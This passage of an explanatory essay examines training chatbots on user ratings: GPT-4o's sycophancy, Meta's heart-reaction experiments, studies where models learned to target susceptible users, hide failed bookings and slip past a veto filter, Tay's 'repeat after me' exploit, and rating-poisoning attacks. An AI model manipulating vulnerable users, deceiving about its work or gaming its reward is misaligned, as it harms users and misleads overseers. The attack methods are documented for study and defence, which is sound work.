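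The rollback removed only the worst of the problem. It restored GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that these included GG. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August, so the milder fault lasted more than four months. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They don't trace these cases to the rating signal, and at least one of the conversations began before the April update.

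### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve both its fixed tests and its A/B tests. It also promised to let some users join an optional "alpha" phase and comment before release, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

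None of these promises removes user ratings from training. OpenAI still called the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its first statement had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It didn't describe the change.

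Judging a model over a longer period may not solve the problem, depending on what OpenAI measures. The company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had also done well at bringing people back daily, so a flattering model can be one that people return to. After GPT-5 came out, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

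### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of ratings. Han and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner test with the heart emoji. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight on the predicted chance of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

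They chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to stay. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of the answers they received on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. This correlation doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users, because contented users may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

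| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the smaller weight and 28% at the larger one. Because hearts are rare, the larger gain is about 280 more hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

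They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a score of this kind has no natural zero and only differences between scores carry meaning. The helpfulness model assumes that annotators prefer one answer to another with a probability that depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

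Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. At the larger weight the score drops by 0.25, which means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. At the smaller weight it drops by 0.07, which means they would choose it about 52% of the time. These losses are moderate, but they don't fit the paper's opening claim that hearts rose by up to 28% with helpfulness and safety maintained.

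The most heavily optimised version also began to overuse farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and could answer gibberish with one goodbye after another. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one, so the model learned to say goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer's reward had led that model to ask too many.

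The farewells probably account for few of the extra hearts. At the larger weight, about 20,800 more messages per million contained "bye". If each had a 0.2% chance of a heart instead of the usual 0.1%, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. A warmer tone more plausibly explains most of the rest. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it was unlikely to make answers more accurate.

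### Meta's case for careful weighting

Han and colleagues don't conclude that developers should ignore hearts. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and their judgements may not match what users care about. Every reward signal has flaws, so a developer can give hearts a modest weight, keep separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compare several weights before choosing one. At a weight of 0.1, the model received more hearts, lost little helpfulness and didn't start repeating farewells. The reward model can also be used to test new versions before release. Its average score across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained on hearts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts, so Meta could predict whether users would like a new version less.

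This is a reasonable argument against excluding user ratings altogether. But at the weight Meta preferred, "bye" was already almost three times as common, and safety violations had risen as much as at the larger weight. Choosing a weight by looking for visible hacks also doesn't protect against hacks nobody has thought to look for. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, in which a heart counts only if the answer also scores high on helpfulness. A farewell could then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

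A later project at Meta restricted the signal further. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would keep chatting, send a heart or thumbs-up, or complain, and found these predictions "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL". Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, which favoured long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of a chat, among thanks and good wishes, which reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Approval rates differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the topic. The reward model also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

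After an unsuccessful trial in the twelfth version, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups and continued chatting only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for the training set. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, so Meta got the commercial result it wanted without training directly on approval.

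That success doesn't fully answer the second view, because Meta had asked the annotators which answers were more engaging. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Fresh data helped, as Cursor had argued, but it helped make the model more engaging. In another A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's users increased depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions.

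### Manipulation learned from simulated users

The harms in Meta's test were mild. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how harmful a model would become if ratings were its only target. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, without needing paired comparisons. In each round, the current model talked to users played by another language model. The researchers labelled conversations with especially high ratings as thumbs-ups and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-downs, trained the model on them, and used the new version in the next round.

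They built four settings in which they expected trouble, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | Why a harmful answer earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wanted support for a destructive urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | The user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
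| Advice on a risky step | A user who took the step enjoyed it at first and rated later answers higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

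Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The user descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and who was more independent. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their worst ideas, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement to relapse earns 1 point from a susceptible user and 0 from anyone else, while honest advice earns 0.2 from a susceptible user and 1 from anyone else. Honest advice for everyone averages 0.984, and encouragement for everyone averages 0.02. A model that couldn't tell users apart would therefore stay honest, but one that could would average 1.0 by changing its advice only to the susceptible 2%. The gain of 0.016 would hardly show in an overall satisfaction figure, but no other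 user's rating falls to offset it.

Paid annotators are harder for a model to exploit than users are. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user who rates her own conversation may already have revealed a great deal about herself that the model could exploit.

### Safety data and veto models

Two safeguards proved weaker than Williams and colleagues expected. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the safeguard was working.

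The second safeguard was a "veto" model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried versions with a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried keeping the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking setting, the model trained with the filter learned to stop telling lies about failed bookings that users would have discovered anyway. It instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for a visit to New York. This kind of dishonesty is harder for customers or a filter to detect.

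In the therapy and political settings, the veto model could recognise most of the harm, but borderline conversations passed the filter, and learning from many of them was enough to make the trained model consistently harmful. A filter with a fixed threshold can therefore remove every example it classifies as bad and still leave examples that together push the model towards harm.

Public benchmarks often missed the change even when no safety data had been added to the training data. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model's scores didn't differ from those of the original. Finding the behaviour would have required conversations like those used in training, which outside evaluators don't have. Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much. When the researchers gave the model a private space to think before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice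 as good for the user.

### How far simulated users support the claim

Williams and colleagues didn't test real people, because repeated releases would have been costly and the settings raise ethical problems. They argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to approve of harmful answers. Users might approve because they like validation, because the damage comes after they rate the answer, or because they can't see what the model did. The argument is most convincing in the booking setting, where any customer who believes a false confirmation has reason to be pleased.

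Other parts of the design are more artificial. The researchers call the setting with risky advice unrealistic. In most settings, the same small model played the user and served as the starting point for training, so the two might have shared blind spots. Commercial developers also combine ratings with rewards for accuracy and helpfulness, while these experiments relied almost entirely on ratings. The result did hold when the researchers left out the hints about gullibility. The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how many such users there are or how often a commercial product would exploit them.

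*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence of how many such users there are. Its researchers used Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, all from one week in December 2025, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

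These conversations followed a pattern similar to that of the simulated therapy chats. False beliefs arose mostly because the chatbot validated what users already thought, and many users asked for this validation and then built on it. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than usual. Most people who had visibly adopted a distorted belief continued to express it and showed no regret, so they were unlikely to correct their feedback later with a thumbs-down.

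These findings make the simulations' premise more credible. The vulnerable share of real users may be well below 2%, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as that share shrank. Vulnerable users also don't necessarily approve of harmful answers, and some people in distress will welcome a firm answer. The Claude study examined how people used an existing model, so it is not direct evidence that training on thumbs-ups made a commercial model target its most susceptible users.

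### How strongly people prefer agreement

People's preference for hearing that they are right is modest and varies between datasets. If they nearly always preferred it, ratings would be useless as a guide to good answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between answers and calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built with crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved agreement.

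Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to deployment feedback, because its votes come from people asking their own questions. When these users made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the gap in favour of the agreeable answer was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes rose, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The labels came from an automated grader that agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. The three collections differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, but the results fit the second view's claim that people judge agreement poorly when the advice is for themselves.

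Sycophancy has sources other than ratings, and ratings may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate sample answers, before any preference training, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, became much more inclined to echo users' opinions in the next stage, which used rewards a program could verify. Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models wrongly agreed about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came directly before the question.

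Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples is more to blame for sycophancy than people's preferences are. Their results count against the idea that approval creates sycophancy where none existed. They are less informative about what happens when a company trains a finished model further on its own users' thumbs-ups, as OpenAI and Meta did.

A slight preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, a gap between two answers' scores multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/λ). Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users 10% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement just 0.1 higher than correction. With λ at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of wrongly agreeing by about 7.4, and the model then does so 45% of the time.

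*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyzes this amplification and proposes a remedy. The developer should pick the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among those no more sycophantic than the model before preference training. In the example, wrongful agreement would stay at or below 10%, while the model could still learn other behavior from the ratings. The remedy depends on measuring sycophancy reliably, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process did not test for it.

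## The case that whoever supplies the feedback steers the model

The third view concerns users who give feedback they don't mean. Most people who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up or sent Meta's chatbot a heart presumably meant it, but a company that trains on its users' reactions lets anyone with an account contribute to the next version, including people who want it to insult strangers, repeat a false claim or write unsafe code. The model also contributes, because it writes the answers that users rate. The usual cautionary example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

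### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the slang of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and was meant to entertain people of that age. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users, and the company wanted to know whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

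*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, counts more than 93,000 tweets by the bot. Within hours Tay had praised Hitler, called the Moon landings a hoax and insulted a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. A week later the company accidentally re-released Tay during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and soon withdrew it again.

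Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company had filtered Tay's material, studied how different groups used the chatbot and stress-tested it, but had overlooked this kind of attack, for which it took full responsibility. The post doesn't identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned, and Microsoft's other statements suggest different explanations. Snopes (2016) quotes an email in which the company linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blames users who abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of an existing function.

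### Echoes and learning

An offensive tweet is evidence of learning only if Tay wrote it because of what earlier users had said. A chatbot can also write one by repeating a user's words on request, or by combining phrases from text its developers collected before release.

Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated what users had told it to say. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructs the first day from tweets and message-board threads that its author went through at the time. Members of /pol/, a 4chan message board known for provocation, began baiting Tay at 11:00. At about 16:50 a user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. The blog concludes that the hours of baiting before then had not corrupted Tay.

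The author withdrew an initial claim that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases and reused them in later conversations, after searching for later uses and finding none. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI security incidents, nevertheless classes Tay as a case of poisoned training data, in which attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew what the bot learned. Both accounts describe people using the function, but they differ on whether the echoes affected what Tay told other people.

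One well-known tweet wasn't prompted by that command. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blog's author considers this a typical mistake for a program that joins related phrases from a large body of text. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Tay drew on filtered public data and on lines written by Microsoft's staff, including comedians. The public data could have supplied the link to Hitler without 4chan's involvement.

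To prove that users steered Tay's learning, someone would need to find a phrase that hostile users introduced and that Tay later used, unprompted, with somebody else. The blog gives no such example, and neither do Neff and Nagy, who set out to study users' reactions rather than Tay's inner workings. They point out that similar code worked well on Chinese social networks, which suggests that Tay's users mattered. But an echo function would produce the same contrast if Chinese users didn't abuse it.

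Microsoft's chatbot Tay only partly supports the view that whoever supplies the feedback steers the model. Within a day, hostile users found a weakness that Microsoft's testers had missed, and the company's quickest remedy was to switch the bot off. But it isn't clear whether those users changed Tay through training, because Microsoft never explained what Tay learned during those hours or which replies this affected.

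### A controlled version of the same loop

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, count Tay as a real attack on a chatbot's learning, but note that little technical information about it is available. They built a loop in which the chatbot certainly did learn from its users. After it held conversations, a training run taught it to imitate what the users had written. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and automated agents played hostile users who inserted abuse into some of the conversations.

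The researchers tested two small chatbots. They built DD-BART themselves. The other, Facebook's BlenderBot, had already been trained on conversations chosen for empathy and other desirable traits. Each training run used 60,000 exchanges. The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic after training, for whichever of three ways of writing the abuse worked best.

| Conversations containing abuse | DD-BART, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
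|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 | 31.8 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 7.6 | 60.5 | 43.2 |

People who wrote ordinary messages rarely received abusive replies unless hostile agents had taken part in at least a tenth of the conversations, though people who were abusive themselves received them much sooner. The true rates are probably higher, because the program that counted toxic replies was tuned to avoid false alarms and missed about a third of the toxic comments in a standard test.

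The agents were more successful with a narrower attack, in which they tried to make the chatbot abusive only when a message contained a particular word. When 10% of the conversations contained abuse, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages with the word and 1.3% of messages without it. BlenderBot mostly resisted this attack until the agents used more repetitive insults, which are easier for a company to spot. It then gave toxic replies to 71% of messages with the word.

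In this loop, the chatbot imitates a hostile user's own words. Ratings give the user less control because a thumbs-up can only reward an answer the model wrote.

### Planting a falsehood with ratings alone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an attacker can steer a model with this weaker form of control. The attacker is an ordinary user, who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data. Because a model's output is partly random, it may sometimes include a false statement. The attacker rewards the model when it does, and training makes the statement more likely. The model can then repeat the statement to other people who ask a plain question about the same subject.

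In their main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The researchers used KTO, the training method from Williams and colleagues' simulations. As an upper limit, they also tested an attacker with direct access to the training data. In the two-choice tests, the model had to pick between a sound answer and the attacker's, and in the open tests it answered freely.

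| What the attacker tried to plant | Attacker's access | Two-choice test | Open test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented creature | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about an invented creature | Prompts and ratings | 51% or 65%, depending on the variant | Little effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | Little effect |
| An insecure coding habit | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

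The results for ordinary users are serious but much weaker than the 97% result. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the creature 5% of the time. Random guessing on a two-choice test would give 50%, so the 51% result means the attack removed the model's preference for the true statement without making it believe the false one. The 65% result shows a real but moderate preference for the false answer. On the false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time even before the attack, because the small model was already inclined to guess on such questions.

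When the model answered freely, it mostly returned to its original knowledge about the creature and the financial news, even in some runs where the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, 16% of free answers contained the planted claim, but few attackers could supply half of a popular product's ratings.

The coding result is more worrying because it didn't depend on the form of the test. The insecure code switched off a check that a website is what it claims to be. The model could already write code this way, so the attacker only had to make that pattern more likely. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is why the attack was easier than planting a new fact. The insecure code also runs normally, so a programmer might approve it without noticing the problem. General knowledge scores hardly moved in any of the attacks, so a company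 that checked only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

These results support only limited conclusions about commercial products. The researchers constructed the feedback logs themselves, trained the model once, and assumed that every rating entered the training data. When they switched to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers, the effect was about 11% on the two-choice test and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is much smaller than 51% or 65%. Both methods also train the model directly on the ratings, whereas Meta first used hearts to train a reward model. Hillel and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 would produce an attacker's chosen text in 43% of attempts, often enough for it to be rated, but they didn't train GPT-5. They acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate safeguards companies may have.

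### How hard an attacker has to push

These experiments tested a few levels of attack. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) works out in theory how the outcome depends on the attacker's strength. In its setup, correctly labelled examples arrive in batches, and the learner updates its weights once on each batch. The attacker sees each batch before the learner does and moves its labels part of the way towards a false target.

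Larger changes cost the attacker more, perhaps because they take more effort or are easier to detect. A number C sets this cost, so a low C means a strong attack. The learner eventually settles, on average, at a distance d from the truth, where 0 means that it has learned the correct rule and 1 means that it has learned the attacker's. For an attacker who plans one step ahead and applies the same change to the whole batch,

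$$d = \frac{1}{\left(\dfrac{P}{P+2}\right)C + 1}$$

where P is the number of examples in a batch. Take C = 1. With one example per batch, the fraction P/(P + 2) is 1/3, so d is 1/(4/3), or 0.75. With ten examples, the fraction is 10/12 and d is about 0.55. As batches grow very large, the fraction approaches 1 and d approaches 0.5. The same attacker therefore moves the learner three quarters of the way to the false target with single examples, but only half of the way with huge batches.

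Small batches help the attacker because changing some examples moves the learner more than changing others. An attacker who handles examples one at a time can make large changes to those that move the learner most and small changes to the rest. In a large batch, one change has to suit all the examples.

A steady increase in d can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, with no warning for an engineer who monitors only accuracy. Suppose the learner sorts examples into two classes by whether its output is positive or negative, and the attacker wants every answer reversed. In the linear case, the learner's weights end up at (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. At d = 0.49, the factor is 0.02, so the outputs are tiny but have the right sign, and every answer is still right. At d = 0.51, the factor is −0.02 and every answer is wrong.

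The collapse comes at C = 1 for very large batches, but a much weaker attack is enough for single examples, where the average learner passes d = 0.5 at C = 3. Small batches also make the learner fluctuate from step to step, and its average accuracy falls more gradually. Margiotta and colleagues found the same general pattern when they attacked networks that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and pictures of cats from dogs.

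Large batches protect the learner only if the attacker must make the same change to every example in a batch. If the attacker can change each example differently, d is 1/(C/3 + 1) for any batch size, so it is again 0.75 at C = 1. Users rate answers one at a time, so a hostile user can also choose each rating separately. However, the attacker in the theory knows the learner's current weights and the correct rule, and can alter other people's data. A hostile chatbot user knows neither and can only add ratings to everybody else's.

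A short release cycle also does not require small batches, since Composer's five-hour cycle uses large ones. The theory gives no reason to think that frequent releases are dangerous if each update draws on a lot of data.

A linear learner computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so changing its weights affects nearly all its answers. This makes it a good model of how pressure on a learner can build up without visible errors and then reverse its behaviour, but it is not a good guide to what an attack on a language model would look like. Hillel and colleagues' model became less reliable about one subject and kept its general knowledge, whereas the linear learner has no separate subjects. The critical value of C also can't be converted into a number of hostile thumbs-ups.

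### Whether honest feedback dilutes an attack

The natural reply to the third view is that a popular product has far more honest users than hostile ones. If training averages over all of them, a few hundred false ratings should disappear among millions of sincere ones. Margiotta and colleagues' theory supports this for their learner. If the attacker can change only a fraction ρ of each batch, the formula becomes

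$$d = \frac{1}{\left(\dfrac{P}{\rho P+2}\right)C + 1}$$

For very large batches at C = 1, an attacker who controls all the data moves the learner to d = 0.5. An attacker who controls a tenth of the data moves it only to 0.09, and one who controls a hundredth moves it to 0.01. Dilution is less effective in small batches. When the attacker controls one example in a batch of ten, d is 0.23.

Weeks and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary conversations dilute a broad attack. With abuse in 1% of conversations, at most 0.2% of replies to ordinary messages became toxic. A company whose users are nearly all sincere has little reason to fear that a few trolls will make its model rude to everyone.

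Hillel and colleagues found much less protection against a narrow attack. With 200 hostile ratings out of 2,000, the model chose the false financial news in 81% of two-choice tests. With 100 hostile ratings against 10,000 honest ones, it still chose the false news in 73%. The attacker's share of the ratings fell from 10% to about 1%, but the success rate fell by only eight points. They conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share.

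The difference probably arises because every clean example in the linear theory helps restore the rule the attacker is trying to change, whereas most honest ratings of a chatbot concern something else. Suppose the online shop's assistant receives 10,000 honest ratings in a month, of which 20 concern refunds requested on day 45. A customer who wants such refunds sends 100 false ratings on that subject. They make up 1% of all the ratings but 83% of those about late refunds. Thousands of honest ratings of kettle recommendations do little to correct the error. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that honest feedback pushes the model in mostly unrelated directions and so can't cancel a consistent push on one point.

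The experiment did not test the strongest version of the argument that honest ratings dilute an attacker's, because its honest ratings came from a general collection. If thousands of users regularly asked about the same financial news and rejected the false answer, their ratings would directly counteract the attacker's. Dilution should therefore work better for popular questions than for obscure ones. But the attacker chooses the question, and honest users can reject a planted answer only if they recognise that it is wrong.

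A company can also dilute an attack by accident. If it trains on a random 1% of its ratings, an attacker needs about 10,000 false ratings to get 100 into the training data. Submitting that many would be tedious for one person but feasible for someone with many automated accounts.

The length of the update cycle matters if an attacker can send many false ratings in a short time. Suppose a service receives 10,000 honest ratings a day, and someone sends 1,000 false ones within five hours. The false ratings make up about a third of the data for a five-hour update but only 0.3% of the data for a monthly one. Monthly retraining is therefore much safer if the share of false ratings determines the outcome, but it offers less protection than it appears to if their number does, as Hillel and colleagues found. With a five-hour cycle, honest ratings can at least counteract the false ones the same day,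 if people ask about the subject and notice the error.

A developer's account, quoted in Exploring Possibility Space, suggests that recovery can be slow. His chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and he traced this to one vitriolic user in the logs. He left it running to see whether other conversations would correct it. After a few months it was much better but still occasionally made racist remarks. This is an anonymous anecdote about a hobby project, but it describes what many people assume happened to Tay and includes the evidence missing in Tay's case.

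### How a model's answers shape its next judge

A model can affect its own training without any hostile user. Composer did so when its broken tool calls removed likely failures from the training data. More generally, a model can affect its training through the reward model, which companies often retrain on ratings of the latest version's answers to keep up with changes in what the model writes. One version's answers therefore help determine how the reward model judges the next version.

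Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They treat it as a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. The language model moves first by producing answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the ratings of those answers. A language model that took this response into account would maximise

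$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here r(x, y) is the current reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The vector 𝓘(x, y) is how the reward model's weights would shift if this answer counted for slightly more in its next training run. The vector ḡ is the direction of weight change that would most increase the average score of the language model's answers. The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two vectors, which is positive if counting this answer for more would raise the average score under the next reward model and negative if it would lower it.

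Standard training uses only r and omits the second term, so it favors any answer that the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on such answers can reinforce the errors that led to the high ratings, so the loop can fail to correct itself. They call this alignment collapse. In their small experiments, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A larger reward model often helped on its own.

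Their proposed correction adds the missing term back. In its simplest form, it lowers an answer's score in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.9 but is worth 0.4, while a candid one scores 0.8 and is worth 0.8. Standard training favours the flattering answer. If the correction subtracts half of the excess, the flattering answer falls to 0.65 and the candid one stays at 0.8, so training favours the candid one.

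Nobody knows an answer's true worth, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two updates. If retraining has just lowered the score for a certain kind of answer, the earlier score was probably too high, and the correction lowers the score further.

They tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, over 500 rounds of training. Another AI model then compared the results on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The version that consulted the rater about each candidate answer beat standard training on 440 questions, lost on 256 and tied on 121. This advantage is partly unfair, because standard training didn't have the rater's information when choosing between answers. The version that relied on past scores won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a small improvement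 that is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.03). These results show that the correction helped, but not that the uncorrected model became worse than it was at the start. The evidence for a collapse comes from simpler simulations, in which standard training first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it.

### When training favours changing the users

A model's answers can change both the reward model and the people who give the feedback. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by learning its readers' tastes, or if its recommendations drive away readers who are hard to predict or make the remaining readers' interests more uniform. The paper's title refers to this second route, in which an algorithm's own behaviour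 changes the data it later receives.

The route may exist without affecting training, and Krueger and colleagues built a simple test to find out when it matters. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction is normally zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step.

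Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Honest predictions give an average total error of 2. A program that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises that number's error to about 1.25 but reduces the other's to zero, so its total is about 1.25. It scores better because it has made the second number easier to predict, even though its predictions of the first are worse.

Ordinary gradient training didn't find this trick. Moving a prediction away from zero increases the error at the current step, and the benefit comes only at the next step, which the gradient doesn't include. The result changed when the researchers kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A copy that happened to make its own future data easier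 to predict had a lower error when the copies were compared, so the outer loop kept it.

In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation to let recommendations change users, so it can't show how easily this happens with real people. They also tested a safeguard that rotates the programs between separate environments, so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. The safeguard worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

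Companies run a similar outer loop when they choose between model versions by their live results, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. A single choice between a few candidates applies far less selection pressure than hundreds of automatic rounds. But if a company keeps choosing the version people return to most often, it may select one that makes people more dependent on it, even if no training run rewarded dependence.

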